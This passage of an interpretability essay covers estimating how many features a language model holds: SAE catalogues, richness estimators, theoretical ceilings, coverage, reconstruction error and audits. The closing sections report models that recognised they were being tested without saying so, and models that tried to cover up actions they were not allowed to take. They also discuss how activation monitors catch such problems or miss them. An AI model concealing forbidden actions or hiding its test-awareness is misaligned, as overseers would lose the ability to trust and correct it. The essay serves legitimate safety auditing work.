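If 200 latents score at least $t$ and nine score $-t$ or lower, the ratio is $(1 + 9)/200 = 5\%$. When the knockoffs are valid, choosing the smallest $t$ whose ratio is at most $q$ keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below $q$.

The guarantee limits the share of accepted latents that have no link of their own to the outcome. It doesn't limit the share that aren't the network's own units, which is the error that matters most here. For example, a latent for "blue square" might predict an outcome very well, and so pass the test, even if the network represents only "blue" and "square".

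Knockoffs are also hard to construct for a dictionary, because the researcher must model how thousands of rarely active latents vary together. When two latents are near duplicates, as often happens after splitting, each provides much the same information as the other, and the test may accept neither. Rare latents don't fire often enough to score highly, so the method would tend to reject real singletons along with the false ones, even though the Chao2 estimate depends on the number of real singletons.

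Even a test that limits false discoveries to 5% of the list may be too lenient. A list of 21,000 features could then contain 1,050 false ones. If these were all singletons, they would raise the estimate slightly more than the 1,000 false singletons in the ten-run example, which raised it from 24,050 to 28,200. Estimating the total therefore requires a separate limit on false discoveries among singletons.

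## Upper limits from geometry and computation

The estimators give only a lower limit, because features that every run misses do not appear in the data. An upper limit might come from theory, since a layer has a fixed dimension and the network has a fixed number of parameters.

Suppose a layer of dimension $d$ represents $M$ features, with up to $k$ of them active at once. Much of the theory gives a dimension sufficient to hold $M$ features, but a layer of that size might hold more. An upper limit on $M$ requires a necessary dimension, below which $M$ features can't fit.

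This section uses GPT-2 small ($d = 768$) as its running example, with $k = 64$, the number of active latents in the main experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues.

### How many directions fit

Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, between any two of the $M$ feature directions. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues include in their survey, is

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{M-d}{d\,(M-1)}}$$

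The Welch bound gives a minimum value for the largest cosine between any two of $M$ directions. In 768 dimensions, it implies that at most about 2,480 directions fit if no two may have a cosine above 0.03. But this minimum never rises above $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, however large $M$ is, so the bound sets no limit on $M$ if slightly larger cosines are allowed.

Random directions give a lower limit on how many directions fit in $d$ dimensions with no pairwise cosine above $\mu$. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* considers $M$ directions whose coordinates are each $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ at random. The chance that at least one pair has a cosine above $\mu$ is at most $M^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. When this is below 1, a suitable set must exist, so at least $e^{d\mu^2/4}$ directions fit. In 768 dimensions, that is about 2,200 directions for $\mu = 0.2$, 32 million for 0.3, and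 more than $10^{40}$ for 0.7, the usual matching threshold. A theorem by Noga Alon gives an upper limit, but it is also exponential in $d$ and has an unspecified constant.

These counts apply to features only as separate directions. When the network adds several directions together, it may not be able to recover which features are active.

### Reading features with a linear probe

A linear probe estimates the strength of feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector $b_i$. If feature $j$ has direction $a_j$ and strength $z_j$, the result is

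$$\hat{z}_i = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* requires the error to stay below $\varepsilon$ for every combination of up to $k$ active features with strengths between −1 and 1. It proves that a dimension of order $k^2 \log M / \varepsilon^2$ is sufficient, and that for a fixed $\varepsilon$ a dimension of order

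$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{M}{k}$$

is necessary. The $k^2$ appears because interference from all $k$ active features might add up in the same direction. The sufficient construction keeps each overlap below $\varepsilon/k$, and the dimension it needs grows with the inverse square of the overlap.

If features are either on or off, a probe can tell which as long as its error is below 0.5. With $k = 64$, each overlap must then be below 0.0078. The Welch bound allows at most 805 directions in 768 dimensions with overlaps this small, so the construction can hold only slightly more features than the layer has dimensions. This limit applies only to this construction, and other sets of probes might do better.

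The necessary dimension covers every possible set of linear probes, so it can give a real ceiling. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the proof requires

$$d > c\,\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{M}{4k+1}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that the proof leaves unspecified. With 64 active features, the result applies only when $M$ is above about 5.2 million, and at that point $d$ must exceed about $9{,}800c$. If $c$ is at least 0.08, a layer of 768 dimensions can't hold 5.2 million features of this kind. If $c$ is 0.05, the ceiling rises to 1.5 billion.

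Adding a threshold and a ReLU to each probe, as an SAE does, doesn't change the order of the limit. But the limit applies only to features that such probes can read in every combination, and a network may work with a much weaker requirement.

The same paper shows that probes $b_i$ can separate features whose writing directions $a_i$ nearly coincide. A survey that matched latents by writing direction alone could merge such features and undercount them. Separating these features requires some of the vectors to be long, so it is impossible when every $a_i$ and $b_i$ has a length close to 1.

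Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, relaxes the requirement to cover every combination. For one fixed set of active features, random directions and no noise, the chance of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\delta$ if

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}$$

The required dimension now grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. With five active features and a 1% chance of failure, 768 dimensions are enough for about a million features, but the formula gives no guarantee with 64 active features.

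With random directions, 64 is too many features to have active at once. By a rough calculation, the interference on any one feature has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{64/768} \approx 0.29$, so an inactive feature would cross a threshold of 0.5 about 4% of the time. With 10,000 features, about 400 inactive ones would look active alongside the 64 real ones. A network that packed its features this densely would need better-chosen directions or a better way of reading them. Vompa points out that transformers can carry out more powerful, iterative kinds of decoding, so language models could hold features that a standard SAE can't read.

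### Sparse recovery

A decoder can do better if it considers all the features together. The standard method in compressed sensing looks at every combination of features that would reproduce the activation and picks the one with the smallest total strength. With suitable directions, this recovers any $k$ active features exactly when $d$ is at least $C k \ln(M/k)$, for some constant $C$. Solving for $M$ gives

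$$M = k\,e^{d/(Ck)}$$

In the GPT-2 example, $M$ is about 10 million if $C = 1$ and about 26,000 if $C = 2$. The result is this sensitive because $C$ is in the exponent, and so is $k$:

| Features active at once | $M$ if $C = 1$ | $M$ if $C = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 850 billion | 5.2 million |
| 64 | 10 million | 26,000 |
| 128 | 52,000 | 2,600 |

Nobody has measured $k$ for GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues set it to 64 in their SAEs, which left about 11% of the variance unexplained, and more features may be active in that remainder. The features may also not use all 768 dimensions equally. The effective rank of the stable latents' directions, which measures how evenly they spread over the space, was about 80% of the full dimension. Using 80% of 768 in the formula would lower the figure from 10 million to about 1 million.

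*Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) gives the constants for random directions when $M$ is much larger than $d$. The standard decoder recovers nearly all combinations of $k$ features if $d$ is above $2k\ln(M/d)$, and fails on a substantial share if $d$ is below it. In the example, that threshold is reached at about 310,000 features. Recovering every combination takes a dimension of about $2ek\ln\left(M/(d\sqrt{\pi})\right)$, which allows only about 12,000 features. Both figures assume this decoder and random directions, but training doesn't choose directions at random.

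An upper limit has to hold for every decoder. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) studied stable recovery, in which the error stays in proportion to the excess when the activation contains a little more than $k$ features. By its theorem, as *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) presents it, stable recovery needs a dimension of at least order $k\log(M/k)$, even with unlimited computing power.

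The formula therefore has the right form for an upper limit, but the constant in the necessary dimension may differ from the one in the sufficient dimension, and it depends on how much error the definition of stability allows. The figures of 26,000 and 10 million use guesses for this constant, so they illustrate the formula but are not actual bounds. The lower figure is below the 50,000 features estimated for this layer when unstable latents count as real.

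Without the stability requirement, the number of features has no upper limit. Donoho and Tanner note that $2k + 1$ random measurements are enough to determine which $k$ features are active and how strongly. With exact numbers, 129 dimensions would be enough to identify 64 active features and their strengths, however many features there were in total, although finding them might require checking every possible set of 64.

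### Numerical precision

Real activations aren't perfectly exact. If each coordinate lies between $-R$ and $R$, and two values must differ by at least $\eta$ to be distinguishable, then a layer has at most $(1 + 2R/\eta)^d$ distinguishable states. Shi and colleagues describe this as a limit on messages, which are not the same as features. To turn it into a limit on features, suppose that each feature is on or off and that any $k$ of them can be on together. The layer must then have a different state for each possible set:

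$$\binom{M}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{2R}{\eta}\right)^d$$

This upper limit applies to any decoder and has no unknown constant. With 256 distinguishable levels per coordinate, the GPT-2 layer could hold at most about $2 \times 10^{30}$ features. With four levels the limit is about 410 million, and with two it is about 100,000.

The right number of levels depends on how much noise the network can tolerate, which may be far more than the rounding error of its arithmetic. The layer could also hold more features if most sets of 64 never occur together, because it would need fewer states to represent the sets that do. It can hold fewer if it must also record how strong each feature is.

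### Storing features and computing them

A network must also compute its features, which may take far more resources than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that receive on-or-off features in superposition and compute $M$ new ones. Each new feature is on when two particular input features are both on. For example, "blue square" is on when "blue" and "square" are both on.

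Their limit comes from counting. The task specifies which pair of inputs belongs to which output, and the same $M$ pairs can go with the outputs in $M!$ different orders. A network design that can handle all of these orders needs a different setting of its parameters for each one. The parameters must therefore hold at least $\log_2 M!$ bits, which is roughly $M \log_2 M$. A layer that connects $n$ neurons to $n$ others has $n^2$ parameters, so with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter,

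$$M = O\left(\frac{n^2}{\log n}\right)$$

By contrast, $n$ neurons can store a number of features exponential in $n$. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the computational limit. These networks use on the order of $\sqrt{M}\log M$ neurons to compute $M$ outputs when at most two inputs are on.

For $n = 768$ and a constant of 1, the formula gives about 62,000 features with logarithms to base 2 and 89,000 with natural logarithms. Counting the bits directly shows how much the estimate depends on the constant. A single 768 by 768 matrix could specify about 42,000 outputs at one bit per parameter and 540,000 at 16 bits. A full GPT-2 block has about 12 times as many parameters, enough for 5.4 million outputs at 16 bits, and the activations at layer 7 are computed by several blocks.

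None of these numbers is an upper limit for GPT-2 itself. The theorem applies to a design that must be able to compute every task in a family, but a trained network computes one function, which may need far fewer parameters. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues in which one layer makes every pairwise combination of its inputs readable. The number of inputs can grow roughly as $n^2$, so the number of combinations can grow roughly as $n^4$, far beyond Adler and Shavit's limit. This is possible because the rule "all pairs" takes few bits to specify.

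The limit is therefore most relevant to features that follow no such rule. Knowledge of individual coffee shops is probably closer to the tasks in the theorem than a grid of colours and shapes is. Adler and Shavit suggest extending the argument to language models by showing that training the same design on differently shuffled text produces different functions, but they don't prove this. Their limit is also looser when the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

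### How the ceilings compare with the floors

For the main GPT-2 setup, the estimated floor was about 18,000 features without the unstable latents and 50,000 with them. The possible ceilings are:

| Source of the limit | Features at $d = 768$, $k = 64$ | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 5.2 million if $c \ge 0.08$, otherwise more | Features that probes can read in every combination |
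| Stable sparse recovery | Unknown; 26,000 and 10 million are illustrations | Features that some decoder can recover despite small errors |
| Precision | 100,000 with two levels, $2 \times 10^{30}$ with 256 | On-or-off features that can occur in any combination |
| Computation | 42,000 to 5.4 million for up to one block | Designs that can compute every task in a family |

None of these upper limits is informative. The limit for linear probes is the most definite, but it is about 100 times the higher floor even if $c$ is large enough. The computational figures start near the floor, but that agreement means little because the limit doesn't apply to a single trained network.

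Some of the missing quantities can be measured. Researchers could add noise to GPT-2's activations until its predictions change, which would suggest a realistic number of levels for the precision limit. Better estimates of how many features are active at once, and of which combinations occur, would improve all the storage limits. Mathematicians could also work out explicit constants for the necessary dimensions. Even then, small errors would change the limits greatly. For example, raising $C$ from 1 to 1.1 in the sparse-recovery formula cuts the GPT-2 figure to a third.

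The storage limits also become looser in larger models. For Llama 3 8B, which has a dimension of 4,096, the sparse-recovery formula with 64 features active gives about $5 \times 10^{15}$ features even for $C = 2$. The computational formula with a constant of 1 gives between 1.4 and 2 million. A version of Adler and Shavit's argument that applied to a single trained network would therefore be the most promising way to get a useful upper limit for a large model.

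## Stating how complete a feature catalogue is

Without a useful upper limit on the number of features, researchers can't say what share of them a catalogue contains. They can still make narrower claims about completeness, some of which don't require knowing the total.

### Four kinds of claim

A claim that a catalogue is complete, or nearly so, can mean four different things:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a discovery curve can add |
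|---|---|---|
| The catalogue lists every feature | An upper limit on the total that equals the number found | New finds refute the claim, but a flat curve doesn't confirm it |
| It lists a given share of the features | Lower and upper limits on the total | A maximum for the share |
| The listed features account for a given share of activity | A definition of activity, and a measurement on a stated kind of text | Direct support, if activity means occurrences in the survey |
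| No feature of a named kind is missing | A search aimed at that kind | Almost nothing |

In the ten-run example, Chao2 gives a lower bound on the total number of features, so the catalogue contains at most about 83% of them. Saying "about 83%" would be a much stronger claim, because the same data could come from a network with 200,000 features, of which the catalogue would contain 10%.

Each claim about completeness also depends on what the catalogue's entries are. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of what the network computes with it. A list of latents that people can describe might cover most of a layer's activity without being a list of the parts the network uses.

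### The case for coverage

In 2012, Anne Chao and the ecologist Lou Jost argued that ecologists should compare surveys at equal coverage rather than at equal size. Suppose one network has 1,000 equally common features and another has 2,000. After 1,000 random finds in each, a researcher will have seen about 632 different features in the first and 787 in the second, so the second appears to have only about a quarter more. Matching the first network's coverage of 63% takes 2,000 finds in the second and raises its count to about 1,264, which restores the true ratio of two to one.

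False finds also affect coverage less than they affect richness. Adding 1,000 false singletons to the ten-run example raised the Chao2 total by 17% but lowered coverage only from 97.5% to 96.7%.

The 96 training runs on GPT-2 show how far coverage and richness can differ. About 10% of latents were unstable, and a latent that appears in only one run (a singleton) is unstable by definition. Singletons therefore make up at most 10% of all the latents found, so at least 90% of the latents in a 97th run should already be on the pooled list.

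Completeness can also be measured by weighting latents by how often they fire. One run had about 1,600 unstable latents, each active on 0.18% of tokens on average, so about 2.9 of the 64 latents active on a typical token were unstable. A catalogue that left out all the unstable latents would still account for about 95% of firings. But if the unstable latents are real features, that catalogue would contain roughly 18,000 of at least 50,000 features, which is at most a little over a third.

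A coverage figure is hard to interpret without its definition. The 90% is a share of the latents in a new run, while the 95% is a share of firings on web text. Many papers instead report the share of variance explained, which gives more weight to strongly active features.

### Rare features that matter

Suppose a network has a feature for some dangerous skill, and the feature is active on one token in a billion. If 300 features are active on a typical token, a billion tokens contain 300 billion occurrences of features, and this feature accounts for one of them. Leaving it out lowers coverage by about three parts in a trillion. Even if a million features this rare were missing, coverage would be 99.9997%, provided no other features were missing.

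In a service that processed a trillion tokens a day, the feature would still be active about 1,000 times a day. The harm would depend on what the network did on those occasions, which coverage doesn't measure.

The feature's average frequency can also be misleading, because the feature might be active on every tenth token of a conversation about one subject and almost never elsewhere. Someone who wanted to use the skill would start that conversation, and the feature would then be active 100 million times as often as in the survey text. Coverage measured on a random sample of text is therefore a poor guide to coverage on text that a user chooses deliberately.

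High coverage therefore doesn't justify concluding that a feature missing from the catalogue is also missing from the network. That conclusion depends on how likely the search was to find the feature if it existed. Suppose an auditor initially gives the network a 50% chance of having the feature. If the search finds such features 95% of the time, failing to find this one lowers the probability to about 5%. If the search finds them 1% of the time, the probability falls only to 49.7%.

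In the widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, a concept that occurred in roughly one token in 12 million had an even chance of having its own latent. A feature active once in a billion tokens is about 80 times rarer, so its absence from that dictionary would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

Features can also be missing for reasons other than rarity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that an SAE underestimates the strength of features that share dimensions with others. This effect grows as features interfere more with one another, and some disappear from the SAE's output altogether. An auditor who knew only how common a feature was could therefore overestimate the chance of finding it.

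### Audits against known lists

An audit against a known list measures the chance of finding features of a particular kind. The auditor takes a list compiled without using the dictionary, confirms that the network has learned the items on it, and looks for a latent for each one.

In the best-known case, Templeton and colleagues found latents for about 60% of the London boroughs in their widest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of individual streets in many areas.

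A person judged what counted as a match from Claude's explanations of the five most active latents. For Richard Feynman, an explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would not count, but one that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", just barely would. A stricter or looser judge might have reported a different percentage.

The audit can also be used as one of the two surveys in the Lincoln-Petersen formula. If the 11.7 million live latents included 60% of all features, the total would be about 19.5 million. This estimate assumes that each latent is a separate real feature and that boroughs are typical features. Boroughs are much more common in text than coffee shops or side streets, so the dictionary probably has less than 60% of the features for London places in general.

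There are also only 32 boroughs, so if we treat them as a sample of similarly common places, finding 19 is consistent with a true share of about 42% to 75%.

An audit based on written explanations can miss a latent that is not among the five strongest or that has a vague explanation, and it can accept a latent that is narrower than its explanation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every use of "stop" scored well on an automated test because the test gave too little weight to cases where the explanation predicted activity but the latent was inactive. They add that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

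Gao and colleagues at OpenAI audited dictionaries without needing explanations of their latents. They collected 61 sets of labelled texts for properties such as sentiment and language. For each property, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent and kept the best score. Scores on GPT-2 small generally improved as dictionaries gained more latents. The method gives a graded result rather than a yes or no, but they warn that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

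Even a perfect score leaves some doubt unless the audit covers the whole list. Suppose a kind has 1,000 members and the auditor finds latents for all of a random sample of 100. At 95% confidence, up to 28 of the 1,000 could still be missing. The auditor also needs a complete list to sample from, which exists for some kinds, such as chemical elements, but not for others, such as ways to deceive people.

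### Concepts without a latent of their own

A concept with no latent of its own may still appear in the dictionary as a combination of latents, as in the New York City example. A borough could be represented by latents for being a London district, being south of the Thames and being on the city's edge. Six latents that are each on or off have 64 combinations, more than enough to distinguish 32 boroughs. If Sonnet represents boroughs this way, the 40% of boroughs without their own latent are not features missing from the dictionary.

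A researcher could test this by training three classifiers to recognize a borough, the first using only the best latent, the second using all the latents, and the third using the network's original activations. If the first fails but the second succeeds, the dictionary expresses the borough as a combination of latents. If only the third succeeds, the information is in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

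The second classifier could succeed even if the network doesn't use the combination, since a classifier with millions of inputs can pick up incidental correlations. The researcher would need to test the classifier on new sentences, then change the relevant latents and see whether the network's answers about the borough change.

This reply defends the dictionary well as a description of the network's activity, but less well as an index. Someone who wants to monitor a dangerous skill looks for an entry named after it. If the skill appears only as a combination of six ordinary latents, none of the six will attract attention, and the search will wrongly suggest that the network lacks the skill.

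### What reconstruction error adds

Audits cover only things people think to look for, but reconstruction error also includes activity nobody has named. The three Sonnet dictionaries each explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% remained unexplained. Missing features could account for part of this.

If they accounted for all of it, the error should approach zero as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of many widths on GPT-4 and found that a curve with a constant term fitted the error much better than one without. For a dictionary with $n$ latents, of which 128 are active at a time, their formula gives the unexplained share of variance as approximately

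$$L(n) = 2.14\,n^{-0.221} + 0.177$$

The first term falls by about 14% each time the number of latents doubles, while the second stays the same:

| Latents | Error that falls with width | Constant error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10.0% | 17.7% | 27.7% |
| 16 million | 5.4% | 17.7% | 23.1% |
| 1 billion | 2.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% |

The widest trained dictionary had 16 million latents, so the last row is an extrapolation. At 16 million latents, missing features account for about 5% of the variance if only the falling part of the error comes from them, and 23% if all of the error does. Neither percentage determines how many features are missing, because a few common ones or billions of rare ones could produce the same error.

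Gao and colleagues had not been sure there should be a constant term. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can represent compactly. Increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 128 reduces the constant only from about 20% to 18%.

The constant also can't hold for every width. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent for every possible activation, so it could reconstruct any activation perfectly with a single active latent. We would learn nothing about the network from such a dictionary, even though its error would be zero. The constant therefore describes the fitted curve only over the range of widths they studied, and a low error alone doesn't show that a dictionary contains the right features.

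How good a reconstruction looks also depends on the scale used to measure it. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their widest dictionary, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on another common scale, which compares the increase in prediction loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) argued that a dictionary with only 10% or 50% of a model's features might increase the model's prediction loss only slightly. A score of 98.2% is therefore compatible with a very incomplete catalogue.

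### Separating the causes of the error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to find out what makes up the variance that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained. They call this variance "dark matter", a phrase Olah had used for rare features that current methods can't find.

Their method tests how much of the error is a linear function of the original activation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each representing one feature. A dictionary with no latent for the second feature returns $(x_1, 0)$, so the error is $(0, x_2)$, which is a linear function of the activation. Now suppose the dictionary has both latents, but the first subtracts 0.5 from its input and returns zero if the result is negative. Its error is $x_1$ when $x_1$ is below 0.5 and 0.5 otherwise, which is not linear. Missing features should therefore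 mostly produce linear error, while the SAE's own distortions should produce nonlinear error.

Engels and colleagues applied this to existing dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. A linear function predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, when the number of active latents was fixed, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same.

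They extended these trends to very wide dictionaries and divided the error into three main parts:

- **Missing features.** This part of the linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow.
- **Persistent linear error.** This part would remain even at very large widths. Engels and colleagues suggest that some regions of the activation space may resist sparse dictionaries and may need a separate, dense component.
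- **Nonlinear error.** This part does not shrink with width and may come from the SAE's own distortion of features.

To test whether the SAE was choosing badly among its latents, they also replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best combination on each token. The search reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

The evidence that the nonlinear error contains few missing features is suggestive but not strong. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each kind of error. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, and an SAE that explains 41% of the nonlinear error may still be finding real structure in it. In other layers, the nonlinear error also seemed to fall somewhat as dictionaries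 grew.

A later paper, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), suggests that the type of text affects how much linear error remains. It compared SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linear. The paper attributes this to medical features that an SAE could have learned but the general dictionaries had left out. A catalogue that explains most of the model's activity on web pages may therefore have large gaps in medicine.

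Artificial data provide a more direct test, because the true features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on data with 3,200 features, a few of them common and many rare. All four explained 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. SAEs that explain the same share of the variance can therefore find very different shares of the features.

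### A template for reporting

No single number covers all four claims, so a catalogue should come with several. The table lists eight items to report and fills them in for the widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, using the figures from Templeton and colleagues:

| Item | What to state | Claude 3 Sonnet, widest dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What the catalogue counts, and in which layer | SAE latents in the middle layer |
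| Matching rule | The test, threshold and grouping procedure | None, since there was one dictionary per width |
| Effort | Runs, width, training text and the test for dead latents | One run of 33.6 million latents, of which 11.7 million were live on 10 million tokens |
| Singletons | Features found in only one run | Undefined with a single run |
| Floor | A lower bound on the total, with and without unstable latents | None |
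| Coverage | The share of activity, with its definition | At least 65% of variance; no estimate for feature occurrences |
| Text | The source of the text and any kinds left out | A mix similar to Sonnet's own training text, without dialogues in the chat format |
| Known-list result | The list, the judging rule and the share found | About 60% of London boroughs |

The matching rule, singletons and floor are missing because there was only one run at this width. A second run would be enough for a first estimate. With two runs of equal size, Chao2 gives the same result as the Lincoln-Petersen formula. If the two runs shared half of their live latents, the floor would be about 23.4 million. The earlier comparison of two runs with nine suggests that this would be far too low, but it would still be better than no floor.

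By contrast, the 96 GPT-2 runs provide a floor and a limit on the share of singletons, but nobody has published an audit of the pooled catalogue against a known list. Adding one would be fairly easy, since it would need no more training.

The filled-in table supports a statement like this: "On text similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training data, this dictionary explains at least 65% of the variance in the middle layer and has latents for about 60% of London boroughs. We have no estimate of what share of the model's features it contains." A claim about a dangerous skill should also include the result of a search for that skill and the lowest frequency at which the search has been shown to work.

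### How laboratories describe completeness now

In 2024, both Anthropic and OpenAI described their largest catalogues as incomplete. Gao and colleagues added that many of their latents for GPT-4 were not yet specific enough to one concept.

Since then, the large laboratories have mostly stopped treating a complete catalogue as the goal. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, opened *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change, with an example from Anthropic. Researchers there had used interpretability to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. They had a specific question and didn't need a full list of features to answer it.

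Some newer tools describe activations without producing a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped auditors find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

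A richness estimate makes no sense for such a tool, because its descriptions are not a fixed set of kinds. But a description can still leave something out, so reconstruction error and known-list audits remain useful. An auditor could give the model 100 prompts that each contain a known fact and count how many descriptions mention it. This check is more important because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions.

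Goodfire has gone back to cataloguing neurons, and Tigges and colleagues published an atlas of them in November 2026. Cammarata contrasts studying a network's own parts with listing hypothesized features and trying to extract them all. The number of neurons is known, so a claim about what share of them people understand is much easier to check. If auditors examine 400 randomly chosen neurons and understand 90% of them, the share for the whole network is probably between 87% and 93%.

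On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a change in its research direction. Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into interpretable parts. A complete account has proved difficult to produce, and the team now focuses on research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

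One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Another reason is that the team increasingly has to investigate particular incidents, such as models trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

Anthropic now monitors models in use with tools that translate their internal activity into text, though Lindsey says these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The most useful measure of completeness for such monitors is how often they miss a given kind of problem. Auditors can estimate this by testing the monitors on known cases, without knowing how many features the model has.
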